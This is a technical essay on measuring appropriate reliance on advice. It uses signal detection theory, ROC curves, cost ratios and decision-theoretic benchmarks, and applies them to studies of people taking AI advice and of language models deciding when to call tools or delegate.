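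## Separating the ability to judge advice from a general tendency to trust

Balanced accuracy, the average of h and s, depends on how willing the agent is to follow advice, though not on how often the advisor is right. An agent that becomes more willing follows more of both the right and the wrong advice, so h rises and s falls. The two changes rarely cancel out, so balanced accuracy can change even though the agent is no better or worse at judging advice.

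### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory measures the ability to judge advice separately from the general tendency to trust it. It assumes that each piece of advice gives the agent an impression, expressed as a number, of how sound the advice is. Right advice tends to produce higher numbers than wrong advice, but the two ranges overlap. The agent follows the advice when the number is above a threshold. Following right advice is a hit and following wrong advice is a false alarm, so the hit rate is h and the false-alarm rate is 1 − s.

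The standard model assumes that the numbers for right and wrong advice have normal distributions with equal variances. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the means. If z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.75) is about 0.67, then

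d′ = z(h) − z(1 − s)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(1 − s)]

A positive c means the agent is reluctant to follow advice, and a negative c means it follows readily, so c measures trust bias. A blind policy follows right and wrong advice at the same rate, so its d′ is 0.

The discriminator follows 75% of right advice and 25% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1.35 and a c of 0. The endoscopists had a d′ of only 0.20 and a c of 0.46.

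Studies of automated aids often report a d′ that doesn't measure the ability to judge advice. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 18 people searched X-ray images of baggage for forbidden items with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The study's d′ measured how well people separated dangerous bags from safe ones with the aid's help. The 90% aid had a d′ of 2.56 on its own, so a person who always repeated its verdict would also have scored 2.56, despite having a d′ of 0 for judging its advice.

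### Moving the threshold

With the 0.9 advisor, the discriminator disagrees with 270 pieces of right advice and 70 of wrong advice in 1,000 steps, so a neutral threshold makes it reject too much. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the best threshold is the point where a piece of advice is as likely to be right as wrong. Under the equal-variance model, this is

c = ln[(1 − q)/q] / d′

For the 0.9 advisor, c is ln(70/270)/1.35, or −1.00. The table shows the results if the discriminator sets its threshold this way for each advisor. The discriminator's d′ is 1.35 in every row.

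| Reliability (r) | c | h | s | Disagreement accuracy | No-skill floor | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1.00 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.833 | 0.794 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.788 | 0.700 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 1.26 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.866 | 0.845 | 0.63 |

With the 0.9 advisor, the discriminator now makes about 57 errors in 340 disagreements, compared with 85 at the neutral threshold and 70 for always trusting the advisor. It beats the floor at all four levels, and its average disagreement accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.81. But its balanced accuracy falls at three of the four levels, because balanced accuracy penalizes adapting to the advisor's reliability.

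Two agents can also have the same balanced accuracy when one trusts too rarely and the other too often. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) studies how language models decide whether to act, which has the same structure as deciding whether to trust. On When2Call, a test of whether a model knows when to call a tool, gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini had 0.64. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. In a sample of 600 examples, gemma-2-9b had a criterion (c) of 0.78. Combined with a balanced accuracy of 0.65, this implies a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.04, so a neutral threshold alone would raise its balanced accuracy to about 0.70.

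Dong and colleagues then changed the models' thresholds by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations. Mistral-Small-24B called the tool on 55% of examples, up from 37%, and its threshold, c, fell from 0.39 to −0.13. The researchers also trained four models to imitate the altered versions of themselves. These models became more willing to act on every outside benchmark the researchers scored, but their ability to tell the two kinds of case apart hardly changed. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had started out reluctant to act, and mostly fell or stayed about the same where it had started out too willing.

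A high c can reflect a preference for answering "No" rather than distrust. Dong and colleagues reversed some of their questions, for example by asking "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "No" meant acting. For 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No". A test that asks "Do you accept this advice?" needs reversed questions for the same reason.

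The criterion c also depends on the test, because it is measured from the midpoint between the average impressions made by right and wrong advice. Suppose an experimenter makes the wrong advice more obviously wrong, lowering its average impression by one standard deviation. If the discriminator keeps the same threshold, its d′ rises to 2.35 and its c rises from 0 to 0.50, which wrongly suggests that it has become more reluctant to follow advice.

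### The curve for all thresholds

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the follow rate on right advice against the follow rate on wrong advice for every possible threshold. The discriminator's curve passes through (0.25, 0.75) at its neutral threshold and (0.63, 0.95) at the threshold suited to the 0.9 advisor. Blind policies lie on the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

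The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen piece of right advice gets a higher trust rating than a randomly chosen piece of wrong advice, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for an agent that cannot tell right advice from wrong and 1 for a perfect judge. In the equal-variance model, the AUC equals the proportion of a standard normal distribution below d′/√2. The discriminator therefore has an AUC of 0.83 at any threshold.

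A single choice between following and rejecting gives only one point on the curve. If we join that point to the two corners with straight lines, the area underneath is exactly (h + s)/2, which is balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is therefore a rough one-point estimate of the AUC, and it falls from 0.75 to 0.66 when the discriminator moves along the same curve.

To draw the rest of the curve, the experimenter needs a graded trust signal, such as the agent's stated probability that the advice is right. A six-point confidence scale gives five thresholds. For a language model, the signal could be the log-probability of following the advice. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measured four models' confidence in their answers to factual questions by averaging the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer. On one set of questions, the AUC for separating right answers from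 wrong ones was between 0.76 and 0.85.

Response time can also work, since people tend to answer faster when they are more confident. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, compared it with confidence ratings in 11 visual detection datasets. The two gave similar estimates of each person's sensitivity, with an average correlation of 0.88.

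The advisor may also report how confident it is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can help people more than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

Like the earlier scores, the AUC has to be calculated separately for each advisor. In the running example, an agent whose trust rating always equals the advisor's reliability has an AUC of 0.5 with each advisor, but 0.76 if all four are pooled.

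The AUC also doesn't depend on where the agent sets its threshold. An agent might rate wrong advice slightly lower than right advice, but rate all advice above 0.9 and follow any advice rated above 0.5. Its AUC could be 0.83, yet it would behave exactly like the always-trust agent. Cacioli (2026) points out in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that two models with the same AUC can have very different criteria and need different fixes. The AUC should therefore appear alongside h and s, which describe what the agent did.

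### Rates of zero and one

When an agent follows all or none of one kind of advice, z is infinite and d′ can't be calculated. This happens often when wrong advice is rare, so researchers usually adjust the rates slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, added 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases, and did the same for false alarms. *The Composite Effect Is Face-Specific in Young but Not Older Adults*, a study of face perception, instead replaced a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases.

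Both adjustments can give a blind agent a misleading score when right and wrong advice are not equally common. With the 0.9 advisor, the always-trust agent follows 270 of 270 pieces of right advice and 70 of 70 pieces of wrong advice. The first adjustment changes these rates to 270.5/271 and 70.5/71. The second rate moves further from 1 because it is based on fewer cases, so the agent gets a d′ of 0.45 even though it does not distinguish right advice from wrong. The never-trust agent gets −0.45. The other adjustment gives nearly the same result.

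One solution is to make the additions proportional to how common each kind of advice is. If q is the proportion of advice that is right, we add q to the count of right advice followed and 2q to the total count of right advice. For wrong advice, we do the same with 1 − q in place of q. Both of the always-trust agent's rates then become 341/342, so its d′ is 0, as it should be.

### Why "bias-free" depends on a model

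d′ is constant along the discriminator's curve because we assumed normal distributions with equal variances. Other assumptions produce other curves. Recall the agent that matches the discriminator's h and s by knowing who is right in half of its disagreements and tossing a coin in the rest. If it guesses "follow" 90% of the time instead of tossing a coin, h becomes 0.95 and s becomes 0.55. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.75, but its d′ rises from 1.35 to 1.77. For this agent, balanced accuracy is free of trust bias and d′ is not.

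Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* that every discrimination score implies a particular curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate. Agents with the same J (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate) lie on a straight line, and agents with the same d′ lie on a symmetrical curve. If the agent's real curve has a different shape from the one the score implies, a change in bias will look like a change in discrimination.

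Unequal variances are a common reason that d′ changes with the threshold. Right advice might vary more than wrong advice in how convincing it looks, for example. In a case described by Miyoshi and colleagues, one distribution's standard deviation is 1.5 times the other's. They measure true sensitivity by d_a, which divides the distance between the means by the root-mean-square of the two standard deviations and equals d′ when the standard deviations are equal. Here d_a is 1.18, but d′ is 1.33 at a strict threshold and 0.67 at a lenient one. A weaker observer with a d_a of 0.39 can have a d′ of 0 and so appear to have no ability.

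Experimenters can check for unequal variances by plotting z(h) against z(1 − s) at several thresholds. If the distributions are normal, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the standard deviations. Equal variances give a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes from 0.78 to 1.18 for the four language models' confidence in their own answers, so no single correction would suit them all. People vary too. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* describes one listener who fits the equal-variance assumption and another who clearly violates it.

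Estimating the slope can be difficult. Cacioli's *LLMs as Signal Detectors* reports the same ratio for Llama-3-8B-Base as 0.78 from a line through the points and 1.17 from a fitted model. The two estimates imply different answers about which distribution is wider.

Levi and colleagues tested five measures on simulated memory experiments in which two conditions had the same sensitivity but different bias. A sound measure should show a significant difference only about 5% of the time. Only d_a stayed near 5% whether the variances were equal or unequal. Even the AUC gave false differences in many cases, because joining a few points with straight lines leaves out an amount of area that depends on where the points are. Larger samples don't help. In earlier simulations that Levi and colleagues replicated, the rate of false differences for a mismatched measure rose to 100% as the samples grew. d_a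 assumes normal distributions, so it wouldn't suit the agent that either knows or guesses.

Research on police lineups shows how a poorly chosen score can do harm. For decades, researchers compared lineup procedures by the ratio of correct to false identifications, which has the same form as the appropriate reliance ratio, h/(1 − s). By this measure, witnesses did better when they saw the photographs one at a time than all together. But the ratio tends to rise when witnesses become more reluctant to identify anyone. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* (Rotello and Chen, 2016) reports that in studies using the area under the ROC curve, showing the photographs together did as well or better.

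The agent's choices alone can't show which curve is right. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* makes this objection to yes/no memory tests, whose scores depend on an unknowable distribution of underlying signals. It is sensible to calculate both J and d′ and check whether they rank the agents in the same order. Agents with similar follow rates are safer to compare, because using the wrong curve matters most when the agents' thresholds are far apart.

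### Ten datasets of people taking AI advice

*Beyond AI advice* applied this theory to more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Its ten datasets cover skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines, criminal rearrest and several kinds of online review. The AI was right 77% of the time on average, and people disagreed with it in about 33% of cases. They disagreed with it when it was right in 21% of all cases and when it was wrong in 13% (the figures are rounded).

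People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and their first answer was wrong, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong. At these rates, they would be right in about 52% of disagreements, compared with 38% if they always ignored the AI and 62% if they always followed it.

Whether advice helps depends on both discrimination and bias. An agent does better with advice than without it if h/(1 − s) is greater than (1 − q)/q. It does better than it would by always following the advice if s/(1 − h) is greater than q/(1 − q). People in these datasets met the first condition (their ratio was 1.7, and the threshold was 0.6) but not the second (their ratio was 1.2, and the threshold was 1.6).

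The paper compared advice with another way of using an AI, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong.

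*Beyond AI advice* concludes that people who receive advice are too poor at telling right advice from wrong, and also follow too little advice. The average rates suggest that following too little advice explains most of the gap between the two methods. From these rates, d′ is 0.43 and c is 0.63 for people taking advice, while d′ is 0.48 and c is −0.31 for the second person. The second person was hardly better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but agreed with it much more often. With their own d′ but the second person's c, people taking advice would have been right in about 61% of disagreements instead of 52%. This estimate is rough because it uses averages over very different datasets.

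The reluctance to follow the AI may also be somewhat overstated. In the four datasets where the researchers relied on a control group, they set a case's follow rate to zero if everyone in that group agreed with the AI, even though there was no disagreement to resolve.

The researchers also built a model that predicts which method will be more accurate from the person's accuracy, the AI's accuracy, d′ and c. It was right in 37 of 41 comparisons, which included groups of people with different skill levels and conditions in which the AI explained its answers. In the hotel-review dataset, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone 51%, so people could have matched or beaten tie-breaking just by following more advice, without judging it any better. In the book-review dataset, people working alone were right 88% of the time, the AI was right 84% of the time, and c was already close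 to neutral, so people with advice could have matched tie-breaking only by becoming much better at telling when the AI was right.

Explanations from the AI didn't consistently improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad or make them more willing to follow it. People who did well on their own also didn't differ systematically from those who did badly, even though the weaker ones had more to gain from following the AI.

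## When following the base rate is the right decision

An agent that knows its advisor is right in four out of five disagreements has good reason to follow advice that looks slightly doubtful. Using this base rate is rational, but if it leads the agent to follow the advice every time, the agent's balanced accuracy is only 0.5. An agent can therefore score poorly for making the best decision, because balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the cases where the advisor is right and the cases where it is wrong.

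### A useful cue that shouldn't change the decision

Suppose the agent gets a yes-or-no cue about each piece of advice it disagrees with. The cue is "yes" for 75% of right advice and 25% of wrong advice, so it is correct 75% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" multiplies the odds that the advisor is right by 0.75/0.25, or 3, and a "no" divides them by 3.

The 0.9 advisor is right in 270 disagreements and wrong in 70, so the odds that its advice is right start at 3.86 to 1. After a "no" they are still 1.29 to 1, a probability of 56%, so the agent should follow the advice whatever the cue. If it rejected the advice whenever the cue was "no", as the discriminator does, it would get 15 fewer answers right.

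The table shows the best use of the cue with each advisor in the running example.

| Reliability (r) | Odds before the cue | Odds after "no" | Odds after "yes" | Best policy | Disagreement accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.86 | 1.29 | 11.57 | Always follow | 0.794 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3.00 | Obey the cue | 0.750 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 1.29 | Obey the cue | 0.750 | 0.75 |
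| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.55 | Never follow | 0.845 | 0.50 |

An agent that uses the cue this way makes 390 errors in the 1,840 disagreements. An agent that follows the cue at every level makes 460, the same number as the discriminator. But the first agent's average balanced accuracy is lower, at 0.625 compared with 0.75.

The cue should change the decision only if a "yes" puts the odds above 1 and a "no" puts them below 1. This requires starting odds between 1/3 and 3, or q between 0.25 and 0.75. In general, a cue that is correct with probability u matters only when q is between 1 − u and u. To be worth following, a cue would have to be correct more than 79% of the time with the 0.9 advisor and more than 97.7% of the time with a 0.99 advisor.

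This result holds less strongly when the agent's impressions are graded. When the discriminator shifted its threshold to suit the 0.9 advisor, it still rejected 37% of the wrong advice, because some of its doubts were strong enough to outweigh the base rate. A yes-or-no cue never produces a doubt stronger than a factor of 3, which is too weak to outweigh that base rate.

### Unequal costs

So far, both mistakes have been equally bad. Let K be the cost of following wrong advice divided by the cost of rejecting right advice. If a piece of advice is right with probability p, following it is the cheaper choice when p/(1 − p) is greater than K. The cue should therefore change the decision only when

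K/3 < q/(1 − q) < 3K

| Cost ratio (K) | Range of q in which the cue matters | Matching range of r when a is 0.70 | Advisors with whom to obey the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 to 0.60 | 0.28 to 0.78 | 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.44 to 0.88 | 0.7 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.40 to 0.86 | 0.61 to 0.93 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.63 to 0.94 | 0.80 to 0.97 | 0.9 |

As the penalty for following wrong advice rises, the range of reliabilities in which the agent should use the cue shifts towards more reliable advisors. With the 0.9 advisor, the agent should ignore the cue if the two mistakes are equally bad, but obey it if K is between 1.29 and 11.6. Above 11.6, the agent should reject the advisor's suggestion whenever they disagree.

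Balanced accuracy ranks agents in the same order as total cost does when K equals q/(1 − q). With the 0.9 advisor, that value of K makes following wrong advice 3.9 times as costly as rejecting right advice. With the 0.3 advisor, it makes rejecting right advice 5.4 times as costly as following wrong advice. Hardly anyone's real costs would depend on the advisor in this way, so balanced accuracy is a poor guide to how an agent should act.

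*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, recommends balanced accuracy when each class should contribute equally, and expected cost when the formula should include each class's frequency.

Expected cost is the cost of each kind of mistake times how often it happens, summed over all kinds. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) divides it by the expected cost of the best constant policy, which always makes the same decision. A ratio above 1 means that the constant policy has the lower expected cost. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, the ratio is 1 minus the skill score against the no-skill floor, and for the discriminator with the 0.9 advisor it is 85/70, or 1.21. If following wrong advice costs twice as much as rejecting correct advice, the discriminator's 67.5 mistaken rejections and 17.5 mistaken acceptances cost 67.5 + 2 × 17.5 = 102.5,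 while always trusting costs 140. The ratio falls to 0.73, so the same behaviour is now clearly better than the constant policy.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) applies both adjustments to accuracy. In the notation used here, its score is

[qh + K(1 − q)s] / [q + K(1 − q)]

where q is the share expected in real use, which may differ from the share in the test. The method also adjusts a model's ratings to the new base rate before turning them into decisions, so a model doesn't lose marks for a threshold that suited the test.

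When nobody knows how much harm each kind of error does, an experimenter can work out which values would justify what people did. The endoscopists rejected 154 right diagnoses from their program and followed 20 wrong ones. K is the harm of following a wrong diagnosis divided by the harm of rejecting a right one. The endoscopists' choices did less harm than either constant policy only if K was in the narrow range between 3.08 and 4.3. Below that range, always following the program would have been better, and above it, never following the program would have been.

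A single cost ratio may also be too simple for medicine, where how bad an error is depends on the diagnosis. Suppose missing a dangerous change is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If the program finds a danger that the doctor didn't see, the doctor should accept its diagnosis whenever it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right. If the program finds nothing where the doctor saw a danger, the doctor should accept its diagnosis only if it has more than a 10 in 11 chance of being right. A doctor who follows both rules will seem credulous in the first situation and stubborn in the second, and h and s calculated over all disagreements wouldn't show why. It therefore makes sense to calculate the rates separately for each diagnosis.

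### Finding insight that the agent has no reason to use

The usual reply to the objection, that balanced accuracy measures discrimination rather than the quality of decisions, is correct but incomplete. With the 0.9 advisor, the agent with the cue makes the best possible decisions by following the advice whether it is right or wrong. Its score of 0.5 describes those choices accurately, but doesn't show that the agent can't tell right advice from wrong, because the agent had no reason to act on what it could tell.

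Asking for a graded trust signal solves this. With the 0.9 advisor, the agent would report a 92% chance that the advice is right after a "yes" and a 56% chance after a "no". It follows the advice in both cases, but its reports have an AUC of 0.75, as they do with the other three advisors.

An experimenter who can observe only choices should include an advisor that is about as accurate as the agent. When they disagree, each is then right about equally often, so any cue better than chance should affect the decision. This is safer than picking a mid-range level, because the experimenter doesn't know in advance how good the agent's cues are. If q were 0.70, an agent whose cue was correct 65% of the time would be right to ignore it.

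Changing the stakes has the same effect without changing the advisor's reliability. If the experimenter deducts 3.86 points for following the 0.9 advisor's wrong advice and 1 point for rejecting its right advice, always following and never following lose the same number of points. The agent should then act on its cue, and the policy that loses the fewest points also has the highest balanced accuracy. This works only if the agent understands the stakes and responds to them.

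Neither method tests whether the agent adapts sensibly to a very good or very bad advisor under ordinary stakes, so it is best to report a score for decisions alongside the score for discrimination. The averages over the four advisors are:

| Agent | Disagreement accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always-trust | 0.437 | 0.50 |
| Prior-matcher | 0.710 | 0.50 |
| Discriminator | 0.750 | 0.75 |
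| Best user of the cue | 0.785 | 0.625 |

Balanced accuracy alone would hide how much better the prior-matcher's decisions are than the always-trust agent's.

### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

A sensible decision can still turn out badly, so Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to defining appropriate reliance by whether the advice was right. In *A Statistical Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (another version of *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*), they instead judge people against the payoff that a rational decision-maker could expect from the same information.

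Their framework uses four quantities. The last column of the table gives an example from the 420 disagreements with the 0.7 advisor. The only information about each case is the 75% cue, and each right answer is worth one point. The agent follows the advice in 168 of the 210 cases where it is right and in 126 of the 210 where it is wrong.

| Quantity | Expected payoff of | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Someone who knows how often each party is right but has no information about the case | 210 |
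| Rational benchmark | Someone who also has the information about the case and uses it perfectly | 315 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Someone who uses the information perfectly but must follow as much advice as the agent did | 273 |
| Actual performance | The agent | 252 |

The baseline is the no-skill floor expressed as a payoff. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, 105 points, is the most that anyone could gain by looking at individual cases. Guo and colleagues measure the agent's losses as fractions of that gain:

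reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − actual performance) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

Here the reliance loss is 42/105, or 0.40. The agent follows 70% of the advice when the best policy follows 50%, so it would lose 42 points even if it chose perfectly which 70% to follow. The discrimination loss is 21/105, or 0.20, because the agent also chooses some of the wrong cases for its 70%.

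Measuring losses in points, unlike counting wrong decisions, accounts for how much each mistake matters. If the advisor and the agent are almost equally likely to be right, choosing the one less likely to be right loses few points on average. A simple count of over-reliance gives that choice the same weight as following advice that was almost certainly wrong.

However, a low discrimination loss doesn't mean that an agent can discriminate. With the same advisor, the always-trust agent has a reliance loss of 1 and a discrimination loss of 0, because an agent that must follow all the advice can't choose which advice to follow. An agent that tosses a coin has a reliance loss of 0 and a discrimination loss of 1. Neither agent can tell good advice from bad, and how their loss divides between the two measures depends entirely on how often they follow the advice. With the 0.9 advisor, the benchmark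 equals the baseline, so both losses are undefined, which is appropriate because the cue has no value there.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment from Lai and Tan (2018), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, in which following the base rate was almost the best anyone could do. The 80 participants in each condition judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with 20 reviews each. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, and a simple program was right 87% of the time. When people saw the program's verdict, their accuracy rose to 61.9%. It rose to 72.5% when they also saw a heatmap of the words that most influenced the program, and to 74.6% when they were told the program's accuracy instead of being shown the heatmap.

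All of these figures are below the rational baseline of 87%, which anyone could have reached by copying the program. In the reanalysis, the rational benchmark was only slightly higher, so even perfect use of people's own judgements would have added little. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was a poor test of whether people and an AI can do better together than either does alone.

The heatmap result also shows how little of the improvement needs to come from telling the program's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Participants in that condition agreed with the program 78.7% of the time and were accurate 72.5% of the time, which means they accepted about 79% of its right verdicts and 74% of its wrong ones. Accepting every verdict would have raised their accuracy by another 14 points and reduced their discrimination to zero.

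In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) list eight earlier experiments on AI explanations, including Lai and Tan's, in which the AI alone did better than people with its help. Their own experiment used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which is where cues about individual cases matter most. On 20 law school entrance questions, the AI was right 65% of the time and people in a pilot study 67%. Showing people the AI's answer and its confidence made them a fifth more accurate than people working alone, and more accurate than the AI. Adding explanations didn't raise accuracy further, because people became more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

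Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than the rational benchmark would, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues infer that explanations should help people recognise the cases where the AI fails, and that adjusting people's overall trust would achieve much less.

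The size of that discrimination loss depends on how much information the rational decision-maker is assumed to have. The main analysis treats the collected data as the true probabilities. With only 20 questions, each answered by many people, the benchmark in effect uses information about which questions the AI got wrong, which no participant could have known. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, to give the benchmark less information, and reached the same conclusions. The ranking of the two losses is therefore more trustworthy than their exact sizes.

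### Scoring language models against the cheapest action

An experimenter who writes the rules of the task can calculate the benchmark exactly. Chu and Huang did this for 324 scenarios in which a language model works with an imperfect partner and makes three decisions in a row. It can, for example, delegate a job, check the partner's work, help the partner or pay for a backup. The prompt gives the probabilities and costs. An answer counts as correct if it has the lowest expected cost, whatever the outcome.

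In one scenario, the model must get three jobs done and can give each one to a partner or a backup. If the partner fails, the model loses 4, 8 and 12 points on the three jobs respectively. The backup always succeeds, but using it loses 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5 points. The partner starts with a 72% chance of success on each job. The first and third jobs are of the same kind, though a software change between them may alter the partner's ability. If the partner succeeds at the first job, its chance on the third rises to 73.5%. Delegating the third job then has an expected loss of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18 points, which is less than the 3.5 points for the backup. If the partner fails at the first job, its chance on the third falls to 51% and the expected loss rises to 5.88 points, so the model should use the backup even though the partner is still more likely to succeed than fail.

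Chu and Huang also measure regret, which takes account of how costly a mistake is:

regret = expected cost of the chosen action − expected cost of the best action

Both terms assume that every later decision is the best possible. In the example, delegating the first job has an expected total of 6.63 points and paying for the backup has 7.54, so the backup's regret is 0.91. To compare scenarios with different costs, the researchers divide regret by the difference in expected total between the best and worst actions. But when there are only two actions, every mistake has a normalized regret of 100%, however small the regret was before dividing.

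The table gives the results for the seven models. The last two columns cover 74 scenarios that begin with an optional test of the partner's work. The test was worth running in 42 of them and not in the other 32.

| Model | Decision accuracy | Normalized regret | Bought the right test when worthwhile (of 42) | Bought a needless test (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 0.22% | 42 | 0 |
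| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 3.72% | 38 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 2.96% | 36 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 1.19% | 36 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 6.68% | 38 | 29 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 5.19% | 33 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 7.99% | 30 | 21 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 314 of the 324 scenarios. Accuracy and regret don't always rank the models in the same order. GPT-6 Luna made 88 mistakes and Gemini 3.8 Flash made 66, but Luna's were less serious on average, although the uncertainty ranges for their regret overlap. The accuracy of DeepSeek and Qwen also depends on formatting, because a reply that the researchers couldn't parse counted as an error and ended the scenario.

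The models bought 108 needless tests in total. Of these, 61 would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have changed the best decision. The 75% cue has no value with the 0.9 advisor for the same reason. In other cases the test was useful, but it saved fewer points than it deducted. For example, every model except Sol bought a test that deducted 0.30 points and reduced later losses by 0.046.

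Models also made the opposite mistake of giving up useful information to lose slightly fewer points in the first round. In 15 scenarios, the action that lost the fewest points in the first round was not the best over all three. In one, two advisers each proposed a route. Reserving both routes lost 1.837 points in the first round, slightly less than the 1.860 lost by relying on one adviser. But relying on one adviser would reveal whether that adviser's route worked, which reduced the expected total loss from 9.28 to 8.68 points. Sol never chose the action with the smallest first-round loss in these scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it in all 15, and a metric that scored each step separately would have counted those choices as correct.

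Chu and Huang tested whether the models' mistakes came from wrong beliefs about the partner by giving them the exact probabilities of the partner's hidden state in 24 scenarios. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones, so having the probabilities was not enough for it to choose well.

This kind of scoring depends on quantities that are usually unknown outside a designed task. An experimenter working with real doctors or software tools has to estimate how often the advisor is right, how informative the agent's cues are, and how bad each mistake would be. If the estimates are off, a sensible agent may score badly. Repeating the calculation over a plausible range of assumptions about how bad one mistake is relative to another, as with the endoscopists, shows how much the result depends on those assumptions.

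Even when the costs are known exactly, a correct action doesn't show how the agent chose it. In 47 of the 324 scenarios, a fixed sequence of actions does as well as the best policy that responds to feedback, so correct decisions there don't show that a model used the feedback. Claude Sonnet 5's testing looks largely like a habit. It bought the right test in 90% of the scenarios where testing was worthwhile, but it also bought a test in 91% of the scenarios where testing wasn't. With the two groups weighted equally, it scores 0.50. Gemini 3.8 Flash also bought the right test 90% of the time and scores 0.55, while Sol scores 1.

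## Learning which advisor is reliable and judging which advice is right

A model that buys tests out of habit, as Claude Sonnet 5 seemed to, makes the right choice whenever testing happens to be worthwhile. An agent can score well on a test of trust for three reasons. It may have a fixed habit, such as always following advice, that happens to suit the advisor. It may have learned how reliable this advisor is and decide accordingly (advisor learning). Or it may discriminate, following the advisor's right advice more often than its wrong advice.

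Learning how reliable an advisor is counts as real learning, but with only one advisor it can look exactly like a habit of trusting. The always-trust agent and the prior-matcher both follow every recommendation from the 0.9 advisor. In the running example, the prior-matcher was given each advisor's reliability. An agent without that information has to learn it from experience, but would still score a balanced accuracy of 0.5 within each reliability level, so that metric doesn't measure what it learned.

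### Pooling good and bad advisors

Suppose a test has 1,000 steps with the 0.9 advisor and 1,000 with the 0.3 advisor. In every disagreement with the first advisor, the prior-matcher follows the advice, which is right 270 times and wrong 70 times. In every disagreement with the second, it rejects the advice, which is right 90 times and wrong 490 times. Over both advisors, h is 270/360, or 0.75, and s is 490/560, or 0.875, so the pooled balanced accuracy is 0.81.

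| Agent | Balanced accuracy at 0.9 | Balanced accuracy at 0.3 | Pooled balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-trust | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prior-matcher | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Discriminator | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Discriminator that adjusts its threshold to each advisor | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

The prior-matcher gets a better pooled score than the discriminator. The agent in the last row scores only slightly better than the prior-matcher, even though it both knows which advisors are reliable and judges their advice.

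The 0.9 advisor supplies 75% of all the right advice in these disagreements but only 12.5% of the wrong advice. For an agent that doesn't discriminate within a level, pooled J is therefore

pooled J = 0.625 × (follow rate with the 0.9 advisor − follow rate with the 0.3 advisor)

The follow rates can differ by at most 1, so the highest pooled balanced accuracy such an agent can reach is 0.81. An agent that followed 80% of the first advisor's advice and 40% of the second's would score 0.625.

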